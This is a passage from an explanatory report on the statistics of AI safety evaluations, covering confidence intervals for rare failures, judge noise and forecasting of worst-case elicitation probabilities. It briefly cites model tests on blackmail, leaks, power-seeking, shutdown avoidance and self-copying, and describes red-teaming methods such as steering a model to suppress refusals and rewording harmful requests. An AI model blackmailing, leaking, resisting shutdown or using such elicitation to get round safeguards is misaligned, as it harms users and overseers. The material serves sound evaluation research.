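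Adjusting for capability doesn't make models from the same developer independent. Across 33 models from seven developers, the developer accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% in resisting jailbreaks. These figures allow for the number of developers, but they don't show that the developers' methods caused the differences, and MMLU and GPQA may miss abilities that matter to an agent. Among three models with nearly equal capability scores, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

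## How much of the difference between models is sampling noise?

If an evaluator retests a model with new prompts, or with new replies to the old ones, the number of failures will usually change even though the model hasn't. For common failures, this sampling noise is small relative to the rate. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 trials, it can be as large as the rate itself and can put two models in the wrong order. Many evaluators don't report it. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a count in which only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test.

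### Intervals for a single failure rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard methods from other sciences to tests of language models. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the evaluator could have asked. If a model fails *k* of *n* independent trials, the observed rate is *p* = *k*/*n*, and its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

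SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed rate. If evaluators repeated the test many times, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. For 20 failures in 1,000 trials, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points and the interval is 1.1% to 2.9%.

This method assumes that the observed rate follows a normal distribution, which is a bad approximation when the number of failures is usually 0, 1 or 2. One failure in 1,000 trials gives an interval that extends below zero. No failures gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against the method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which is the basis for the normal approximation. When failures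 are rare, even 1,000 trials are too few. If the true rate is 0.1%, the evaluator sees no failures 37% of the time, and the interval then misses the true rate, so its actual coverage is about 63%.

The table compares the normal interval with three alternatives for tests of 1,000 trials.

| Failures | Normal | Wilson | Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.38% | 0% to 0.37% | 0.003% to 0.37% |
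| 1 | −0.10% to 0.30% | 0.02% to 0.56% | 0.003% to 0.56% | 0.02% to 0.56% |
| 3 | −0.04% to 0.64% | 0.10% to 0.88% | 0.06% to 0.87% | 0.11% to 0.87% |
| 20 | 1.13% to 2.87% | 1.30% to 3.07% | 1.23% to 3.07% | 1.30% to 3.07% |

The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from the possible true rate instead of the observed one. The exact interval excludes a possible true rate only if, at that rate, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, or of a count at least as low, would be below 2.5%. The Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of the distribution that results from treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then updating on the data.

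Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. But in a safety claim, an interval that is slightly too wide does less harm than one that is too narrow. The Bayesian interval also depends on the prior when there are no failures. With the Jeffreys prior, which the smoothing formula for zeros is based on, the upper limit for 0 failures in 1,000 is 0.25% instead of 0.37%.

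### The rule of three

When a model never fails, a simple formula gives an upper limit on its failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% limit is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small rates, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. No failures in 1,000 trials therefore gives an upper limit of about 0.3%. (The limits in the table are nearer 3.7/n because they leave 2.5% on each side instead of 5% on one.)

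Ten of the twelve models in the InjecAgent results from earlier sections had no failures in 50 trials. The upper confidence limit on each model's failure rate is about 6%, so their true rates could still differ greatly. An evaluator would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to lower that limit to 1 in 100,000.

### What can a clean result prove?

An upper limit describes which rates are still possible. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks instead how far a result should change someone's mind. She compares two hypotheses: the model fails at an unacceptable rate *p*, or at a lower, acceptable rate *rp*. In most of her examples *r* is 0.5, so the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the odds that the model has the unacceptable rate are multiplied by

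[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

The evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which a single result could change the odds in favour of safety, given a fixed testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a clean result on the largest test the budget allows. Multiplying the odds by a factor *F* takes roughly ln *F* / [p(1 − r)] clean trials.

The table applies this to a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests.

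| Unacceptable rate | Chance that a model with this rate never fails in 520 trials | Factor by which a clean result raises the odds of safety | Clean trials needed for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

An AdvBench run with no failures is good evidence against a 1% failure rate but almost no evidence against a 0.01% rate. With at most 100,000 prompts, a run with no failures can't double the odds that a model is safe if the unacceptable failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. This calculation compares the unacceptable rate with half that rate, and comparing it with zero would only halve the number of trials required. Kaur concludes that safety claims about such rare failures need other kinds of evidence.

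Her other main conclusion, that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure, is easy to misread. With 520 prompts and an unacceptable rate of 1%, a clean result changes the odds more than a single failure does, but both favour safety. A 1% rate would produce about five failures on average and a 0.5% rate two or three, so a single failure suggests the lower rate. A single failure counts against the model only when the unacceptable rate is below about 0.27%. A reproducible failure also proves that the model is capable of the behaviour, which no number of clean trials can disprove.

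The calculation assumes independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. A stricter judge changes what counts as a failure, and so changes the failure rate. A clean result is evidence about ordinary use only if the test prompts resemble real requests or something else links test results to ordinary use. Kaur found that prompts within AdvBench and HarmBench resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled a sample of real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

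The same formula covers human or automated attackers who adapt to the model's replies, but the inputs are then the probabilities that a whole campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and against a safe one. If these are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If they are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns multiply the odds by less than eight. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a failed attack informative. The evaluator has to count campaigns, not individual prompts, and measure the method's success rate on a model known to have the dangerous capability.

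Kaur also audited eight test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. On seven of them, a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. None of the eight meets that standard for a model with a 0.1% failure rate, which would have a 12% chance of finishing even the largest suite without a failure. The audit assumes these failure rates and uses only the number of prompts in each suite, so it compares the suites' sizes and not their quality. The eight suites include a multiple-choice knowledge test and a test of over-refusal.

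### Comparing two models

Suppose two models have true failure rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, and an evaluator tests each one 1,000 times. The expected counts are 1 and 3 failures. Counts of rare, independent events approximately follow a Poisson distribution, in which a count of *k* has probability e^(−m)mᵏ/k!, where *m* is the expected count. Adding up the probabilities of every pair of counts in which the safer model has at least as many failures as the other gives 22.5%. The two models tie in 13% of comparisons, and the safer model has more failures in 9%.

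Even a result of 1 failure for one model and 3 for the other would be weak evidence that their safety differs. If the models were equally safe and had four failures between them, the split would be at least that uneven 62.5% of the time. With 10,000 trials each, the chance that the safer model ties or does worse falls below 0.1%.

Showing that two models differ takes more data than showing that one model's rate is low. In the audit of eight suites, the chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% ranged from 15% to 59%. For AdvBench, it was 23%. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting that fall would require about 3,700 prompts per model.

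Those figures treat the two models' results as independent samples, but evaluators usually give both models the same prompts. Miller recommends using this by calculating the difference on each prompt and then averaging the differences. The variance of the average difference is

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

The covariance is positive if the models tend to fail on the same prompts, and the comparison is then more precise. If the two variances are equal and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's own example with these values gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.)

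In an invented example, model A fails 20 of 1,000 prompts and model B fails 32. If the results are treated as independent samples, the difference of 1.2 percentage points has a 95% interval from −0.2 to 2.6, so the models might be equally safe. But if both models fail on 18 of the same prompts, A alone fails on 2, and B alone fails on 14, a paired analysis narrows the interval to 0.4 to 2.0. McNemar's test uses only the 16 prompts where the models differ. If the models were equally safe, a split of 2 to 14 or worse in either direction would happen about four times in 1,000. Pairing helps much less if the models fail on different prompts.

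### When 1,000 replies aren't 1,000 trials

Many evaluators sample several replies to each prompt. Suppose one evaluator samples ten replies to each of 100 prompts, and the model fails every time on one prompt and never on the others. That is 10 failures in 1,000 replies, and the usual formula gives an interval of 0.4% to 1.6%. But only one prompt in the sample of 100 caused failures, and the exact interval for one in 100 is 0.03% to 5.4%.

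Miller separates the two sources of noise. If each of *n* prompts gets *K* replies, the variance of the average score is

[variance between prompts + (average variance within a prompt) / K] / n

More replies per question reduce only the second part. In his example, where the probability of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two replies cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of replies can cut it by more than two-thirds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates the two kinds of noise separately across many models and tests.

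Anthropic's report on Claude 2 shows how the share of prompts that get a harmful reply can be confused with the share of replies that are harmful. Kaur notes that the model gave a harmful reply to 4 of 328 prompts, which gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the first share. But Anthropic sampled five replies per prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so a reader can't calculate the second, which is closer to what a user would experience.

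Paraphrases cause a similar problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests whether further training changes a model's safety-related behaviour. One of its tests has 30 questions, each in six wordings. Kaplan treats the questions as the independent units and resamples whole questions to calculate uncertainty. If replies to paraphrases had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect, which the previous section applied to model families, would be 3.5, and the 180 prompts would give about as much information as 51 independent ones. Kaplan also compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which shows how large a difference noise alone can produce.

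Miller handles such groups with clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the usual formula. On three tests with Anthropic models, the clustered standard errors were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the ordinary ones. Anthropic recommends clustering on whatever the evaluator drew at random, such as a passage shared by several questions.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of ignoring these groups by repeatedly drawing 100 maths problems from a larger pool. The average score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so their actual coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

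Resampling whole templates raised coverage to 85%, which was still too low because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ. On a programming test with tasks from only one source, the same method's coverage was zero. Qiu instead estimated the correlation within groups from earlier results and widened the intervals accordingly, which gave coverage of 93% to 98% for single attempts. When a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, coverage was only 76% with ten templates, so this method may not suit attack success rates that allow many tries.

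### Judges add noise that more prompts can't remove

All of these intervals assume the scoring is fixed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used three AI judges to grade 141 replies to prompts from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. It then used a statistical model to divide the variance of the average score among its sources. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44%, and disagreements about particular replies for another 17%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, although its effect varied between judges.

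In his applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included these sources. Adding prompts doesn't reduce this part of the error. In data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, intervals based on one judge and one set of instructions contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons, because they narrowed around that judge's answer. Using three judges and three sets of instructions on the safety data would cut the standard error by about half, at nine times the cost.

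Messing's correction accounts for judges that the evaluator could have used but didn't. This makes it too conservative for a claim only about scores from one named panel, but a claim about how often a model is unsafe has to account for the choice of judge.

### Putting an interval on a rank

Uncertainty in the rates makes a ranking uncertain too. One way to show this is to test every pair of models and count, for each model, how many others are clearly better and how many are clearly worse. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of clearly better models, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse.

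The table does this for five invented models, each tested independently 1,000 times. With ten pairs, some differences may look significant by chance, so the tests use Holm's correction. It multiplies the smallest p-value by ten, the next smallest by nine, and so on, stopping at the first that isn't significant.

| Model | Failures | Rank | Clearly better models | Clearly worse models | Range of ranks |
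|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | None | C, D, E | 1 to 2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | None | D, E | 1 to 3 |
| C | 14 | 3 | A | E | 2 to 4 |
| D | 20 | 4 | A, B | E | 3 to 4 |
| E | 60 | 5 | A, B, C, D | None | 5 |

Only E has a definite rank. Another option is to resample the prompts many times and rank the models each time, which keeps the pairing between models. But this doesn't work for a model with no failures, because any resample of 1,000 passes is another 1,000 passes, so its result appears to have no uncertainty.

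Large tests can leave ranks uncertain too. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) compared nine models' published scores on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. After correction for comparing all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in rank weren't statistically significant. Pairing the results by question might have separated more of the models, but Chandrahas had only overall scores.

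The interval also depends on what the evaluator allows to vary. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents that work in a computer's command line. Its published intervals count only the variation from rerunning the same tasks, and they do not overlap for 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

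Model rankings can change for reasons other than sampling noise. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) compared two small models on science questions. Qwen2-1.5B was 3.8 percentage points behind Llama-3.2-3B when the prompt contained no solved examples, and 16.6 points ahead when it contained two. Both gaps were much too large to be due to chance. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen 6.4 points ahead and hides the reversal. Li and Ni therefore name a winner only if the same model is clearly ahead in every setting.

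### Noise makes correlations smaller

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether two safety tests agree across models, but each measured rate is partly noise. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its measured scores that comes from real differences between models:

reliability = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance of noise)

If the noise in one test is independent of the noise in the other, it increases both variances but leaves the covariance the same on average. The expected Pearson correlation is therefore approximately

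observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the expected observed correlation is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Reliabilities this low are plausible for rare failures. If the models' true failure rates average 0.1% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, 1,000 trials per model add noise of about the same size, so the reliability is 0.5. With 10,000 trials per model, the reliability rises to 0.91 and the expected observed correlation to 0.73.

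Low agreement between two tests may therefore mean only that both are noisy. Noise alone is unlikely to explain low agreement in the agent-safety audit, where random halves of the same benchmark agreed closely.

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed reversing the formula by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. In the example, 0.4/0.5 gives back 0.8. But the reliabilities have to be estimated, and dividing by an estimate near zero can give absurd results. Li and Ni applied the correction to two measures of how hard images are for a neural network to learn, in each of 100 image classes. The corrected correlation was outside the possible range of −1 to 1 in 70 classes, and the largest had a magnitude of about 24,000.

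They also prove that, under fairly weak conditions, the correction's mean squared error is infinite whenever chance can bring an estimated reliability arbitrarily close to zero. Calculating the correlation and the reliabilities from separate training runs doesn't solve this. Their alternative first tests whether both reliabilities are clearly above zero. If not, it leaves the correlation uncorrected. Otherwise it divides by the upper confidence limits of the reliabilities, which makes the correction smaller.

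In simulations with 500 items and reliabilities of 0.2, this rule cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 20 items, about the number of models in a typical safety comparison, it made no correction 94% of the time and was no more accurate than the uncorrected figure. For a small table, running more trials per model is usually better than correcting the correlation afterwards.

Errors that both tests share, such as one judge's bias against a model's style, can instead make the correlation too high, and Spearman's correction would then make it higher still.

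### Pulling noisy rates towards the average

With many models and few trials each, the highest and lowest observed rates are usually partly due to luck. A hierarchical model reduces this effect by partial pooling, as it did for model families in the previous section. Here it pulls each model's observed rate towards the group average, most strongly for models with few trials.

Bowyer and colleagues use a hierarchical model for grouped questions, drawing each group's success rate from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for values between 0 and 1. In their simulations with few questions, neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave reliable intervals, so they recommend Bayesian methods for such data. However, they simulated the data from the same kind of hierarchical model, which real failure rates may not follow.

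Applied to safety results, the beta distribution has an average *m* and a concentration *d*, which is larger when the models are more alike. A model with *k* failures in *n* trials then has an estimated rate of

(k + dm) / (n + d)

The formula is equivalent to adding *d* imaginary trials in which the model fails at the group's average rate. Suppose the average is 0.2% and *d* is 1,000.

| | Failures | Trials | Observed rate | Hierarchical estimate |
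|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0.10% |
| Model G | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.60% |
| Model H | 3 | 100 | 3.0% | 0.45% |

The estimate for F is more plausible than zero. But H, which has the highest observed failure rate, now has a lower estimated rate than G. Lowering H's estimate is partly justified, because three failures in 100 trials are a small sample. Still, a model with the group's average rate would have only about a 1 in 900 chance of failing three or more times in 100 trials, so H may differ from the others. The formula lowers H's estimate anyway, because it assumes that the models are alike.

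This assumption works well when models differ only slightly, but badly when one has a serious flaw that the others lack. An analyst can use a distribution that allows for occasional extreme values, so that a clear outlier's estimate moves less, but a few dozen models provide little information about how common such outliers are. Reporting the raw counts next to the estimates would show readers that H failed three times in 100 trials. Testing H another 1,000 times would show whether its rate is closer to 3% or to 0.2%.

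## What do these summaries miss when a rare failure is what matters?

A failure rate is an average over queries, so it doesn't show whether a model fails occasionally on every query or every time on a few. This difference usually matters little for common, mild failures, but when a single failure could do serious harm, it affects who can cause the failure, how often, and whether a test is likely to find it.

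### Two models with the same failure rate

Suppose a new hypothetical model, A, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any query, while another, B, always fails on one query in 10,000 and never fails on the others. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *k* independent replies is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 63% for both models over 10,000 independent queries with one reply each. A count of failures would look the same for both, even though A's failures depend on chance in the replies and B's depend on which queries people send.

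The models differ once someone can repeat a query. An attacker needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of one failure from A, and no query works better than another. Anyone who finds one of B's bad queries can repeat the failure and tell others how. Sampling a second reply and comparing the two would catch most of A's failures but none of B's. Blocking known bad queries only helps with B.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For A, this probability is 0.01% on every query, while for B it is 100% on one query in 10,000 and zero on the rest.

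Measuring an elicitation probability usually means sampling the same query many times, which is a poor way to find B's failures. If an evaluator spends 10,000 replies on 100 queries with 100 replies each, the chance of seeing a failure is still 63% for A but only 1% for B. Spreading the replies over many queries and then repeating any query that fails works better. Ten repeats would be enough to tell the models apart, because B would fail all ten times and A would have only a 0.1% chance of failing again.

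### Four ways to summarize the worst cases

- The tail quantile for one query in *n* is the elicitation probability that only that share of queries reaches.
- Expected shortfall is the mean of the worst given share, such as the worst 1%.
- Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among a given number of queries.
- The chance of at least one failure depends on every query's elicitation probability. If these are p₁ to pₙ and each query gets one reply, it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

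| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| At least one failure in 10,000 different queries | 63% | 63% |
| Tail quantile, one query in 100 | 0.01% | 0% |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of queries | 0.01% | 1% |
| Worst-query risk in 10,000 queries | 0.01% | 100% in 63% of samples, otherwise 0% |
| At least one failure in 100 repeats of the worst possible query | 1% | 100% |

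The chance of at least one failure suits release decisions when a single failure is unacceptable and users mostly send different queries. Worst-query risk is more useful when attackers can search for a bad query and reuse it, or when many people are likely to send the same query. A tail quantile suits a fixed standard, such as that no more than one query in 100,000 may have an elicitation probability above 1%. But it doesn't measure anything beyond the chosen point, which is why B looks perfect at one query in 100.

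Expected shortfall is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%, so it suits losses that add up. Suppose two agents each make 1,000 purchases and lose money on 20 of them. Agent C loses $100 each time. Agent D loses $100 on 15 purchases and $10,000 on the other five. Both have a failure rate of 2%, and the tenth-largest loss, which marks the worst 1%, is $100 for both. The mean of the ten largest losses is $100 for C and $5,050 for D. Like other averages, expected shortfall doesn't suit harm grades from 0 to 5.

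### The largest value depends on how long you look

Adding queries to a test can raise the largest observed value but never lower it. An evaluator who tries 1,000 queries on model B has a 10% chance of including a bad one, and with 100,000 queries the chance is above 99.99%. The evaluator will probably report a worst-query risk of zero from the shorter test and almost certainly 100% from the longer one. Comparing the worst result from 1,000 queries on one model with the worst from 100,000 on another therefore mostly measures the difference in test size. An evaluator can instead compare the same tail quantile for both models, or repeatedly draw 1,000 queries from the larger test and average the maximums of those draws.

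Sampling noise also inflates the estimated maximum. Suppose every query has a 0.01% chance of eliciting a failure from model A, and an evaluator samples 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries. About 100 of the million replies will be failures, mostly on different queries. A query with one failure has an observed elicitation probability of 1%, and there is a 39% chance that at least one query has two or more failures. The evaluator would therefore report a worst-query risk of 1% or 2% instead of 0.01%. Resampling the worst few queries and estimating their rates from only the new replies removes this upward bias.

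### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

Tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model may answer billions a day. Jones and colleagues try to forecast the risk from the worst query in a large deployment, using a much smaller test. Their method relies on differences in failure probability among queries that haven't yet produced a failure.

They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

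ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. For a probability of one in a million the score is −2.6, for 1% it is −1.5 and for 50% it is 0.4. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score follows a straight line:

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. At the tail quantile, the share is 1/n, so the score is −(ln n + b)/a. The paper prints the opposite sign before *b*. Jones and colleagues fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

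The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a straight tail on this scale. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, but they can't prove that elicitation probabilities have one.

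Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4, and extending the line means assuming that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase.

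| Queries | Exponent | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The forecast is sensitive to the points that set the slope. If the elicitation probability at one query in 1,000 were 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the same calculation would give 18% for 100,000 queries. A line fitted to ten points is less sensitive than a line through two, but Jones and colleagues still list this sensitivity as a limitation.

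### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main tests used requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw the information out. The researchers calculated the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions would each answer a query with one particular harmful sentence. This calculation doesn't require repeated sampling. They then used the results from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

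For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in each test, which amounts to assuming that −ln p is log-normal. This uses more of the data, but ordinary queries then determine the forecast for the extreme ones.

Jones and colleagues measured log error, the distance between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true risk, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10. The average error was 1.7 for the straight-line method (typically a factor of about 50) and 2.4 for the log-normal fit (about 250). The next table shows their results for each test size, averaged over the nine deployment sizes.

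| Queries in the test | Straight line: log error | Straight line: factor | Log-normal: log error | Log-normal: factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02 | 105 | 2.41 | 256 |
| 200 | 1.70 | 50 | 2.40 | 251 |
| 500 | 1.63 | 42 | 2.35 | 223 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 22 | 2.33 | 212 |

Adding queries helps the straight-line method much more, because its ten highest scores then lie further into the tail. With only 100 queries, those ten scores are a tenth of the test.

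The average error was a factor of 50, or 1.7 orders of magnitude, but the errors were skewed. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. A developer who relied on a single forecast would usually be roughly right but sometimes badly wrong. Absolute errors averaged less than 0.02 only because the probabilities themselves were tiny.

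The direction of the errors matters for safety because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is. The straight-line method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%. Jones and colleagues say an unbiased method would underestimate it half the time. For the straight-line method, which forecasts a tail quantile, the expected rate should arguably be about 63%. That is the probability, 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, that the largest of *n* elicitation probabilities is above the quantile that one query in *n* exceeds. Even a perfect forecast of the quantile would therefore be too low in about 63% of cases. Since the straight-line method was too low in only 34%, its fitted lines must have tended to overestimate the quantile.

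The difference between the methods was larger for a second quantity, the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a threshold between 10% and 90%. For this quantity, the researchers used the probability of a key word in the harmful sentence, and made forecasts only when fewer than one in n queries exceeded the threshold, where n was the number of queries in the test. As the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the straight-line method's log error fell from 0.84 to 0.76, while the log-normal fit's rose from 3.3 to 4.0. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 queries, with an average log error of 1.3 for the straight-line method and 2.5 for the log-normal fit. In these tests, the chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

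Counting only exact sentences as failures is narrow, since a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 replies per query and searched them for a key word. The average log error was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5, but the worst-query risks were much larger here, which leaves less room for error on a log scale. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

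Jones and colleagues also tested the method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying oneself elsewhere, varying the developer's instructions to the model. The method's average absolute error in worst-query risk was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. On the harder cases, where no instructions in the test had produced a probability above 0.5, the method's error was 0.14 and the log-normal fit's was 0.18.

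All of these tests assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model break that assumption, and so do users who find new uses for it. The largest deployments were also at most about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of billions of queries. More fundamentally, the method needs a gradual slope from safe queries to dangerous ones, which Model B lacks. If a test misses Model B's bad queries, every measured elicitation probability is zero, so there is no slope to fit a line to.

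### The same question, asked 10,000 times

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute when an elicitation probability is one in 10,000. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show why a single reply isn't enough. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks, and compared one reply generated by choosing the most probable next word at every step with 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

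| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request. Which model looks safer can therefore depend on how many attempts the evaluator allows.

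Counting a request as a failure if even one of 10,000 replies is flagged also magnifies the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 will flag at least one reply to 63% of requests that never produce a harmful answer. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that this judge wrongly flags at most about two in 100,000 of Olmo's safe replies, but its rate may differ for other models.

To avoid sampling 10,000 replies, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which makes refusals less likely. They sample from the unsafe version and give each harmful reply a weight:

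weight = probability of the reply under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

The sum of the harmful replies' weights, divided by the total number of replies, estimates the original model's elicitation probability. Suppose that probability is 0.01% and the unsafe version responds harmfully 20% of the time. Of 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.01%. With 500 replies from the original model instead, there would be about a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

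The estimate is unreliable if the unsafe version rarely produces the harmful replies that the original model prefers. A few replies then have very large weights and determine the result. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the two versions' word probabilities or by switching back to the original model partway through a reply. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

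Because the estimates needed less computation, the researchers could test how much wording matters. Grok-3 wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to trick the model. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's elicitation probability was about one in a million, but it was 19% with the most harmful rewording. Choosing the worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the typical effect, and more rewordings would probably have found a worse one. Still, a result for one wording is clearly a poor guide to what users will get when they ask the same thing in their own words. The smallest estimates, such as five in a trillion for another request to Phi-4, are far too low to check with 10,000 ordinary samples.

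The 7,725 rewordings also allowed a forecast of worst-query risk. If *F* is the share of queries with an elicitation probability at or below a threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is

1 − Fⁿ

For example, if one query in 1,000 is above the threshold, the chance of seeing at least one is 63% in 1,000 queries and 99.995% in 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated *F* from 30% of the rewordings and accurately predicted the worst-query risk in the other 70%. They split the rewordings at random, so most requests would appear in both parts. This is an easier test than predicting results for new topics.

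The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial models. It also depends on an AI judge, and the experiments covered only single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

### Correlation doesn't show whether extremes coincide

Sometimes it matters whether two rare failures happen together. Suppose a developer puts two safeguards around a model, and each misses one harmful prompt in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same prompt one time in a million, but if they fail on the same prompts, both miss one in 1,000 and the second safeguard adds nothing. The correlation between the safeguards' risk scores doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

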